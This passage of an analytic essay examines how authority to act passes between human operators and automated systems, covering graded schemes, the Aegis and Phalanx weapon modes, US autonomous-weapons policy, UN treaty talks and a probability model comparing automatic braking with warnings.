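This partly answers the complaint that automatic systems bind people to decisions made by somebody else. Like Ulysses at the mast, the pilot accepts the restriction personally and knows roughly what danger to expect. But a pilot on the ground may not foresee a situation any better than an engineer can. PACT allows for this by letting the pilot change levels in flight and interrupt the computer even at level 5, if the pilot is conscious, notices the problem and has time.

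### Authority that changes hands more than once

The schemes so far move authority in one direction as time runs out. Harel's approach also has an older version with four classes, in which authority changes hands at every step:

- In routine operation the operators decide, because they know the procedures.
- In exceptional conditions the machine decides, because the operators may not know all the relevant procedures or what their actions will do.
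- If the machine cannot solve the problem, the operators take over for troubleshooting.
- In an emergency the machine decides again, because people under stress tend to repeat what they do in routine operation, even when it no longer fits.

The third step is the unusual one. *When to automate?* explains that manual control is best for solving problems because people can investigate by trial and error. This makes sense if there is time for several attempts and the errors are survivable. An emergency removes at least one of these conditions, so it is reasonable to stop troubleshooting then. But the machine may have no solution in the emergency either, since it had none before the operators took over.

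Harel uses two Air France accidents to argue that authority can wrongly shift to either the pilots or the automation. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and left the aircraft to pilots who could not cope. Flight 296, an Airbus A320, flew into trees at an air show in 1988. Harel thinks the automation took over too early and stopped the pilots from climbing away.

The second accident is a weak example. Investigators attributed it to pilot error, mainly flying too low and too slowly, and found that the automatic systems had worked as designed. Also, the aircraft was at about 30 feet with trees ahead, so very little time was left, and Harel's rule says the machine should be in charge when time is that short.

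### More authority for the human when the situation is new

Cummings would allocate tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Skills such as holding an aircraft level are the best candidates for automation, as long as the sensors are reliable. Tasks that follow rules, such as working through a checklist, may also suit a machine if the rules are well tested. When no rule covers the situation, people have to reason from what they know about the system, and machines can help mainly by organising the information. Cummings would rely on human expertise where uncertainty is greatest, with the machine as an assistant.

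Abnormal situations usually involve more uncertainty, so allocating authority by uncertainty gives humans more authority as abnormality rises. This matches the classic arrangement Bainbridge examined, in which operators are responsible for abnormal conditions. But allocation by uncertainty alone doesn't account for cases in which the expert has no time to think.

The proposal in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, December 2025) has a similar gap. It would set the AI's authority by the risk of the task. AI could decide alone on low-risk tasks such as data entry. On moderate-risk tasks such as moderating online content, it could propose decisions under human supervision. On high-risk tasks such as controlling surgical robots or deploying autonomous weapons, it would only support a human who makes the final decision.

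Liu and Xu insist that the human's decision take effect, so a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system must be able to change its result. This is a good test of whether the human has real authority. However, the class depends on the type of task and doesn't change during an operation, so a weapon would need a human decision whether its operator had five minutes or five seconds.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a proposal from March 2026 for infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, combine both directions. They match four types of oversight to different work:

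- AI acts without a human in routine operation and where milliseconds count, such as when balancing the load on a power grid.
- AI acts while a human supervises and can override it in steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- AI needs a human's approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a service.
- In a crisis, especially an unexpected one, humans set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which a problem passes to someone more senior.

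The list seems to assign a large power failure to both the AI and humans. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this by letting a system switch between types of oversight or use several at once. Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019 illustrates the idea, although the equipment was much simpler than AI. After a lightning strike, several generators stopped supplying power and the grid's frequency began to fall. Automatic relays disconnected about a million customers within moments to stop the fall. Control room staff then decided when it was safe to reconnect them, and power was back within about 45 minutes.

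This works when someone can divide the event into a fast part and a slow part. It works much less well when a single decision has to be both immediate and carefully considered. Sharma and Pursiainen recognise that humans cannot be fully relied on to handle the unexpected, because stress and information overload impair their judgment just when the AI may be outside the conditions it was built for.

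### Time left, novelty, stakes and reversibility

These schemes conflict because abnormality has at least four components: how much time is left, how new the situation is, how much is at stake, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. A single scale from routine to critical combines them, although some can be reasons to give authority to the human while others are reasons to give it to the machine.

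Time pressure and novelty cause most of the disagreement. Inagaki's main example, an engine failure during take-off, is urgent but familiar. Designers have had decades to work out the correct response, so a machine can carry it out if the sensors are right. The hydraulic failure at Sioux City was new, but the crew had time to experiment. Someone can consistently want the machine to decide in the first case and the crew in the second.

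Skilled people can sometimes handle something new in much less time. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after it left New York. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. In simulations, pilots who turned back at once sometimes reached a runway, but when investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the aircraft did not reach one. Human judgment was valuable on that flight, but it took time that a machine might have saved.

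A situation can also be new to the machine but not to the human, or the reverse. A city with every traffic light out may be new to a driverless car but familiar to a driver who has been through a power cut. An unusual combination of faults may be new to a crew even though the computer's designers simulated it. A scheme therefore has to account for what is new to each party, which is harder to measure than the time left.

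Higher stakes make it more important to choose the better decision-maker, but they don't determine whether that is the human or the machine. Liu and Xu treat high stakes as a reason to give the decision to a human, whereas the F-16's system takes control because the pilot is about to die.

Reversibility is a clearer guide if designers consider both acting and not acting. It favours an automatic reactor trip, for instance, but counts against an automatic nuclear launch by a country that can safely wait. It does not help when acting and waiting could both cause irreversible harm.

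Designers still have to turn these components into a class. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) face a similar problem in deciding which jobs a bank should automate. They score four risks from 0 to 1 and check them starting with the hardest to reverse. A job fails if any score reaches 0.70 or the weighted average of all four reaches 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk would pass each separate test but fail on the average.

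A graded scheme could use a separate limit on each component to catch a single extreme value, and an average to catch several moderate ones. But a high average can't show who should decide, because very little time favours the machine and very high novelty favours the human, yet both raise the average. The scheme would have to keep the components separate and include a rule for when they conflict.

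### A ship under attack

For example, a warship might be patrolling near a coast with both civilian and military air traffic. If its defence system needs ten seconds to launch an interceptor and hit an incoming object, the time available for a decision is the object's distance divided by its speed, minus ten seconds. The crew might need 30 seconds to check an object and decide whether to fire.

The scheme treats anything with more than three minutes available as routine, 30 seconds to three minutes as caution, and less than 30 seconds as critical. Time alone would make every airliner that passed close by critical, so the machine may fire only if the object's speed, height and course also match a known type of missile.

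| Class | Object | Time to decide | What the machine may do | Who decides whether to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Aircraft 90 km away, flying at 250 metres a second | 350 seconds | Track it and suggest what it is | Crew |
| Caution | Aircraft 30 km away, approaching at 300 metres a second and not answering the radio | 90 seconds | Aim a weapon and ask for approval | Crew |
| Critical | Known type of missile 20 km away, approaching at 800 metres a second | 15 seconds | Announce that it will fire, then fire unless the crew veto it | Crew until the veto window closes, then machine |

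In the routine case, the crew have time to call the aircraft, check its flight plan and wait. If the aircraft then turns towards the ship and stops answering, the class changes to caution. The machine does more of the preparation, but it still does not fire if the crew do nothing.

For the missile, the system reverses this default and acts unless the crew veto the action within 15 seconds. They need 30 seconds to check the object properly, so they could probably stop only an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a friendly aircraft they had already identified. The machine therefore has authority in most cases where something could go wrong. That may be justified, because the threat is familiar and the ship would probably be hit if the system waited for approval. Once the missile is gone, the system returns to caution, and the captain must confirm before it returns to routine.

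Now suppose an object appears from behind a headland 2.4 km away, approaching at 120 metres a second. It will arrive in 20 seconds, which leaves ten to decide. Its shape and course match no missile in the system's records, and it is transmitting the emergency code that civilian aircraft use. It could be an aircraft in distress or a new type of attack drone imitating one.

The scheme gives no clear answer. The time available makes the situation critical, but the object doesn't match a known missile, so the machine isn't allowed to fire. Giving the decision to the crew doesn't solve the problem, because they need 30 seconds to decide and have only ten. Whoever chose the system's default has in effect made the decision, because nobody is likely to fire if the system needs the crew's approval, and the system is likely to fire if they only have a veto.

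A designer who wanted to calculate the right default would need the probability p that the object is a drone, and nobody has a reliable value for p because nobody has seen such an object before. Suppose that a drone would kill 40 of the crew, that the aircraft would have ten people on board, and that firing would always destroy the object. An average of 40p people would die if the ship held fire and 10(1 − p) if it fired, so firing would save more lives if p were greater than 0.2. Some people would demand a higher probability before firing, because the sailors accepted the risks of military service and the passengers did not. Choosing the threshold is therefore a value judgment, and Moor would want people to make it before the ship sails.

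*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes driverless cars that have full authority to drive within conditions that people define, such as certain roads and weather, and none outside them. The more advanced of these cars must be able to reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without human help. A ship under attack has no such state, though it could release decoys and try to jam the object's guidance. These measures would do less irreversible harm than firing but might not stop the object.

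The captain's best chance to improve the decision comes earlier, when choosing how far to stay from the headland. If the ship had stayed 6 km away, the same object would have taken 50 seconds to arrive, leaving the crew 40 seconds to decide when they need only 30.

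## How armed forces and states divide authority today

Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, has settings much like those on the imaginary warship. It links a ship's radar and computers to its missiles and can run an engagement from detection to launch. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018):

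- In Manual, the crew direct each engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target and the crew decide whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but someone must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets criteria the crew have entered, unless someone stops it.

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special moves from level 5 to level 6, because it is the only mode in which the ship fires if the crew do nothing. P. W. Singer gave a different list of modes in *Wired for War* (2009), including a "casualty" mode in which the system does whatever it calculates will save the ship. The lists may differ because Aegis has gone through many versions, and the Navy does not publish all the details.

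The captain decides how to use these settings, within rules of engagement set higher up the chain of command. The crew enter "doctrine statements", which describe a class of object by features such as speed, height and direction, and specify what Aegis may do about it. A captain can therefore allow automatic fire at fast, low objects from one direction and keep everything else on Manual. The crew can cancel a single engagement or disable all launches by turning a key, called the fire inhibit switch.

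This is probably the closest thing to a graded scheme in military service. People set the rule in advance, and the machine's authority depends on what the radar detects. But the machine has that authority only if the captain has activated the statement, which captains normally don't do in peacetime.

### Guns and interceptors for the last few seconds

If a missile gets past a ship's longer-range defences, the last layer is often Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, it can search for a target, track it, fire and check whether it has hit without any action by the crew, though they can order it to hold fire. The crew can instead choose a manual mode, in which the gun tracks the target but fires only when someone presses the fire button.

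Phalanx operators have very little time to intervene. The gun is effective to about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and one at Mach 3 covers it in about a second and a half. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

The gun's mistakes can cause harm despite its short range. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The *Jarrett*'s crew could in principle have held fire, but a burst lasts only a second or two.

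On land, Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors. Operators normally approve launches against the rest, although the system can reportedly fire automatically. Even when operators approve launches, the computer decides almost alone which rockets to ignore, because operators have little chance to question its judgment that a rocket is harmless.

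Crews of Israeli and American tanks fitted with the Trophy system do not have time to approve or veto each interception. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away, at 300 metres a second, arrives in a third of a second. The crew decide when to switch Trophy on, and from then on it intercepts whatever it identifies as a threat to the tank.

Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with an automatic mode or were developing them. These weapons have attracted much less opposition than other autonomous weapons, mainly because they fire at objects and protect people who would otherwise have no defence.

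### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued the original version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who led its revision, told Breaking Defense in 2022 that its fundamental approach remained sound, and the 2023 version kept that approach.

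The directive's central rule is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting.

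The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't require a human to approve each attack either.

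The directive's definitions are more precise than its central rule:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can step in and stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.

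Under these definitions, a weapon can be autonomous even if a human can veto its actions. A destroyer with Aegis in Auto-Special is therefore an autonomous weapon under supervision.

A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks; a model of tank would be too general. In a case Just Security describes, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

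The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input. But a drone could stay within those limits and still hit a tank that was never part of the formation the commander meant to attack.

In the United States, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon allows enough human judgment, that its operators can understand it and switch its functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military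 need.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from ordinary testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical attacks, or against saturation attacks, in which many threats arrive at once
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

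The two exemptions for supervised defence apply only to weapons that fire at equipment. A gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles could qualify, but one that automatically shoots at attackers on foot would need the full review.

The exemption for time-critical attacks is the part of the directive that most resembles a graded scheme, but it only changes which officials must approve a weapon before it enters service. Who decides to fire during an attack still depends on the weapon's design, the rules of engagement and the captain's settings.

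The directive also leaves out mines and cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urges the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. The directive allows fully autonomous offensive weapons once the senior officials approve them. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military currently authorises no such weapons, which may be true but doesn't follow from the text.

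### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year. The update was still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have been published by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can check, but it may not stay in force for long.

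CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broad rewrite of the present definitions, so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the explosive. This would close a gap in the present definitions, which class a missile that only hits targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous, even if the operator selected them by accepting everything the software proposed.

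In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

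Read strictly, a duty to allow supervision would rule out some weapons that the directive allows, because an operator can't supervise a drone that has lost its radio link.

Written rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. The office responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that some weapons and projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

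The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

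### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. His objection would no longer apply if the models improved enough, unlike an objection based on human dignity.

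Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The two sides thus disagreed less about what Claude should do at the time than about who could change the limit later. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Liang describes as part of an unprecedented campaign of coercion against an American technology company.

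OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published some of the wording. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This wording requires no more human control than those rules already do. One of them, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

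The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. There is a good reason for this, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have its own override. But refusing to supply a system is a different kind of power, and it was one of the few checks on these weapons from outside the government. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but does not specify how quickly they must be able to do so.

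### China, Russia, Britain and NATO

China told UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its definition of these weapons is very narrow and apparently excludes any weapon that can be switched off. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

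Much less is publicly known about what China's forces use. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Advertising claims reported by a rival government are weak evidence of how the Chinese military divides authority between humans and machines.

In its papers for the UN talks, Russia accepts that humans should keep control of weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It considers existing law sufficient and opposes a new treaty. Its forces may already allow less human control than these papers suggest. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and hit a target without an operator, even when jamming cuts off its radio.

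Britain's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not require someone to supervise each attack as it happens, because a system defending a warship from hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than any human could react. Britain would accept human involvement at an earlier stage, such as when people design the system and set its limits. The Royal Navy has already used Phalanx, an automated defensive gun, for decades.

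NATO has no common rule on who must decide to fire. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, includes a principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles contain nearly the same words. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume edited by Williams and Scharre for one of NATO's commands, includes a chapter by Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer, on how the alliance's targeting process builds in human decisions before a weapon is deployed. The views in the volume are the contributors' own. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, an American system that uses AI to help staff find and prioritise targets, but people still decide whether to strike.

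### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Electronic jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards terminal autonomy, in which a drone steers itself for the last part of an attack. A pilot flies a small drone by video link and marks a target on the screen. The drone's computer then tracks the target's image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the link during the last few hundred metres.

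Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures are hard to check in a war, but the benefit is large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

The US definitions class these drones as semi-autonomous because a person chooses each target. The pilot has ultimate authority when marking the target but may lose it seconds later if the link fails, and then can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. A torpedo's crew accept the same limit, though a drone usually flies without control for a much shorter time.

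Just Security places Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, near this boundary. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust course after losing the signal and use their onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets.

There is much less evidence of machines choosing whom or what to attack. The account of the V2U comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and a drone's ability to choose a target doesn't show that it did so in a particular strike. The best-known earlier case has the same weakness. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya hunting retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer denies it.

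A drone's hardware may not show who has authority over it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still approve each attack. An army might need only a new order or a software update to drop that step, and its commanders would have a strong reason to drop it if jamming made approval impossible.

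### Pledges about nuclear weapons

States have been much more willing to reserve for humans the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. It was the two countries' first such joint statement. It is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president with a few minutes to decide depends on whoever, or whatever, reports that missiles are coming. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so a country could honour it while leaving the warning of an attack entirely to a machine.

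Russia has been less forthcoming. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. China partly did so in a statement in Lima six months later, but Russia was not a party to it.

US law is weaker than the pledges. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A 2023 bill to prohibit autonomous launch decisions did not become law. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would revive the idea by banning the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that.

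### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The talks seemed to gain momentum in 2026. In September an expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat chairing the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

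On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A similar resolution had passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with the United States and Russia among those against. These resolutions show wide support for new rules, but they are not binding.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on 21 November the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). They did not decide what the instrument would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

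Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without those two countries, as states did with landmines and cluster bombs, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

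### Reserved by type or graded by situation

Some of these rules reserve certain kinds of decisions for humans in all circumstances, while others let the division of authority depend on the situation.

| Rule or system | What the division depends on | Who may decide to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges | Type of weapon | Humans only |
| Directive 3000.09 | Type of weapon, target and use | Machine may, usually after senior review |
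| British policy | Context | Machine may, with suitable human involvement |
| Aegis doctrine statements | Speed, height and direction of the object | Crew or machine, as the captain has set |
| Phalanx | Mode the crew choose | Crew in manual mode, machine in automatic mode |
| Trophy | Whether the crew have switched it on | Machine |

None of the four states considered here requires a human to make every decision to attack people. The ICRC wants them to, and the US directive goes partway by excluding weapons that target people from its defensive exemptions. But it still allows the Pentagon to approve such a weapon after a full review.

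None of these rules uses classes such as routine, caution and critical to move authority from a human to a machine. The directive comes closest when it refers to time-critical and saturation attacks, but it sets no threshold in seconds or missiles for either. Aegis can apply exact limits, but to the incoming object rather than to how abnormal the whole situation is.

Air-defence forces do have classes of abnormality for another purpose. In American doctrine, a warning of white means that an air attack is unlikely, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. Commanders separately set how freely units may fire:

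- Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

Together these come close to a graded scheme, but a commander has to set weapons free, because a red warning doesn't do so automatically. The settings also govern a unit's freedom to fire regardless of whether a person or a computer pulls the trigger, so they don't determine which prevails when the two disagree.

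*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) proposes a different kind of scale for uncrewed craft. The study was done at the US Naval Postgraduate School with funding from the missile maker Raytheon. A craft would earn a qualification for each of four levels of mission, much as a sailor does. At level 1 it could help rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard, with a commander close by. At level 2 it could do rescue work at long range. At level 3 it could use lethal force on long missions, such as those against pirates, and at level 4 it could operate where an enemy is trying to deceive it.

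At level 4 a human must confirm whether a target is friend, enemy or neutral, and must authorise lethal force. To show why, Brutzman and colleagues describe a hospital ship that an enemy has made appear to emit a warship's radio and radar signals. A robot swarm that reacts immediately attacks the ship, which is a war crime, while one that must wait for human confirmation does not. Aegis in Auto-Special gives the machine more authority when an attack is fast, whereas this proposal gives the human more when the evidence may be false. An enemy could easily combine a fast attack with false evidence.

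## When automatic action does better than warning a human

Road accidents are a simpler setting for comparing a machine that acts with one that only warns, because an enemy seldom feeds false evidence to a car's sensors. Inagaki and Sheridan compared the two using a small probability model of a driver who fails to brake. The model shows why automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning does, and why preventing more accidents isn't enough to justify automatic braking.

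### A driver who fails to brake

In the model, the car ahead slows down sharply and the driver behind, perhaps distracted, does not react. The following car's computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is already braking. It intervenes only if it concludes that the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, and it can be wrong about either. The model uses these symbols:

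- U means that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it is safe.
- A means that the driver really is taking action by braking, and NA that the driver is taking no action.
- Quotation marks show what the computer believes, so "U" means that it judges the situation unsafe, whether or not it is.
- P(X|Y) is the probability of X if Y is true. For example, P("U"|U) is the chance that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, and P("U"|S) is the chance that it sees danger where there is none.
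- IA means that the driver initiates an action, in this case braking, after a warning.

Suppose the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer gets both judgments right:

Prevention by action = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning requires the same two judgments, but the driver must then respond properly and in time:

Prevention by warning = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

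P(IA|warning) cannot exceed 1, so a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking does. It prevents fewer if any drivers ignore it or respond too late.

If the situation is safe and the driver is not braking, both designs also have the same chance of intervening by mistake, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, but false braking may cause a rear-end collision.

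The computer can also intervene when the driver is already braking, with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake. The driver would feel slightly stronger braking than expected, or hear a redundant warning.

### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Inagaki and Sheridan give no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Suppose the computer detects 95% of unsafe situations, recognises 99% of cases in which the driver is not braking, and falsely detects danger in 1% of safe situations. Suppose 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of the accidents, and a warning prevents 0.94 × 0.7 = 66%.

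The rarity of danger weakens the case for braking. Suppose that only one moment in 10,000 is unsafe, and that the driver is not braking in any of them. In 10,000 moments, the computer will on average intervene correctly 0.94 times and falsely 9,999 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 times. False interventions outnumber correct ones by about 105 to 1, even though the computer judges 99% of safe moments correctly.

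Over the same 10,000 moments, automatic braking prevents 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 more accidents than a warning would, but the 99 false interventions each cost more. It is worth it only if an accident costs more than 99 / 0.28, or about 351, times the extra cost of false braking over a false warning. If u is the share of moments that are unsafe, the general condition is:

Accident cost / extra cost of a false intervention > [(1 − u) / u] × [P("U"|S) / P("U"|U)] × 1 / [1 − P(IA|warning)]

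The check on whether the driver is braking drops out because it affects correct and false interventions equally.

On an empty road, the ratio may easily reach 351, because a serious crash does great harm and braking for no reason does almost none. In traffic, false braking can itself cause a crash. If one in 100 false brakings caused a crash as bad as those the system was meant to prevent, an accident would be at most 100 times as harmful as a false intervention, and the system would do more harm than a warning.

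The condition also depends on how many drivers respond to warnings in time. If 95% did, the threshold would rise from 351 to about 2,100, because automatic braking would prevent few additional accidents. If only 10% did, the threshold would fall to about 117. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger for a distracted motorist than for a trained pilot who is watching the instruments.

No carmaker could sell a system with the false-alarm rate in this example. If each moment lasted a second, the car would brake needlessly about 36 times an hour. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would lower the threshold to about 3.5, so preventing them may do more to justify automatic braking than detecting the last few per cent of dangers.

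### What the model assumes

Multiplying the probabilities that each judgment is right is valid only if their errors are independent, meaning that an error in judging the traffic makes an error about the driver neither more nor less likely. A shared processor or power supply could break this assumption by making both checks fail at once. This makes little difference for braking, because if the two judgments are right 95% and 99% of the time, both are right at once between 94% and 95% of the time, however closely their errors are linked.

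Treating the driver's response rate as fixed is a more serious simplification. A driver who has heard 105 false warnings for every true one will probably respond to fewer than 70% of warnings. False alarms do less harm when the car only warns, but they make the next warning less effective.

Correct warnings can also make drivers slower to react when a warning fails to come. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. They had no alerts in the first three trials. In the next seven, they got an alert whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students responded significantly later than before because they had come to rely on the alert. The model doesn't include this effect, because in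 the model a driver whom the computer fails to warn is no worse off than one without the system.

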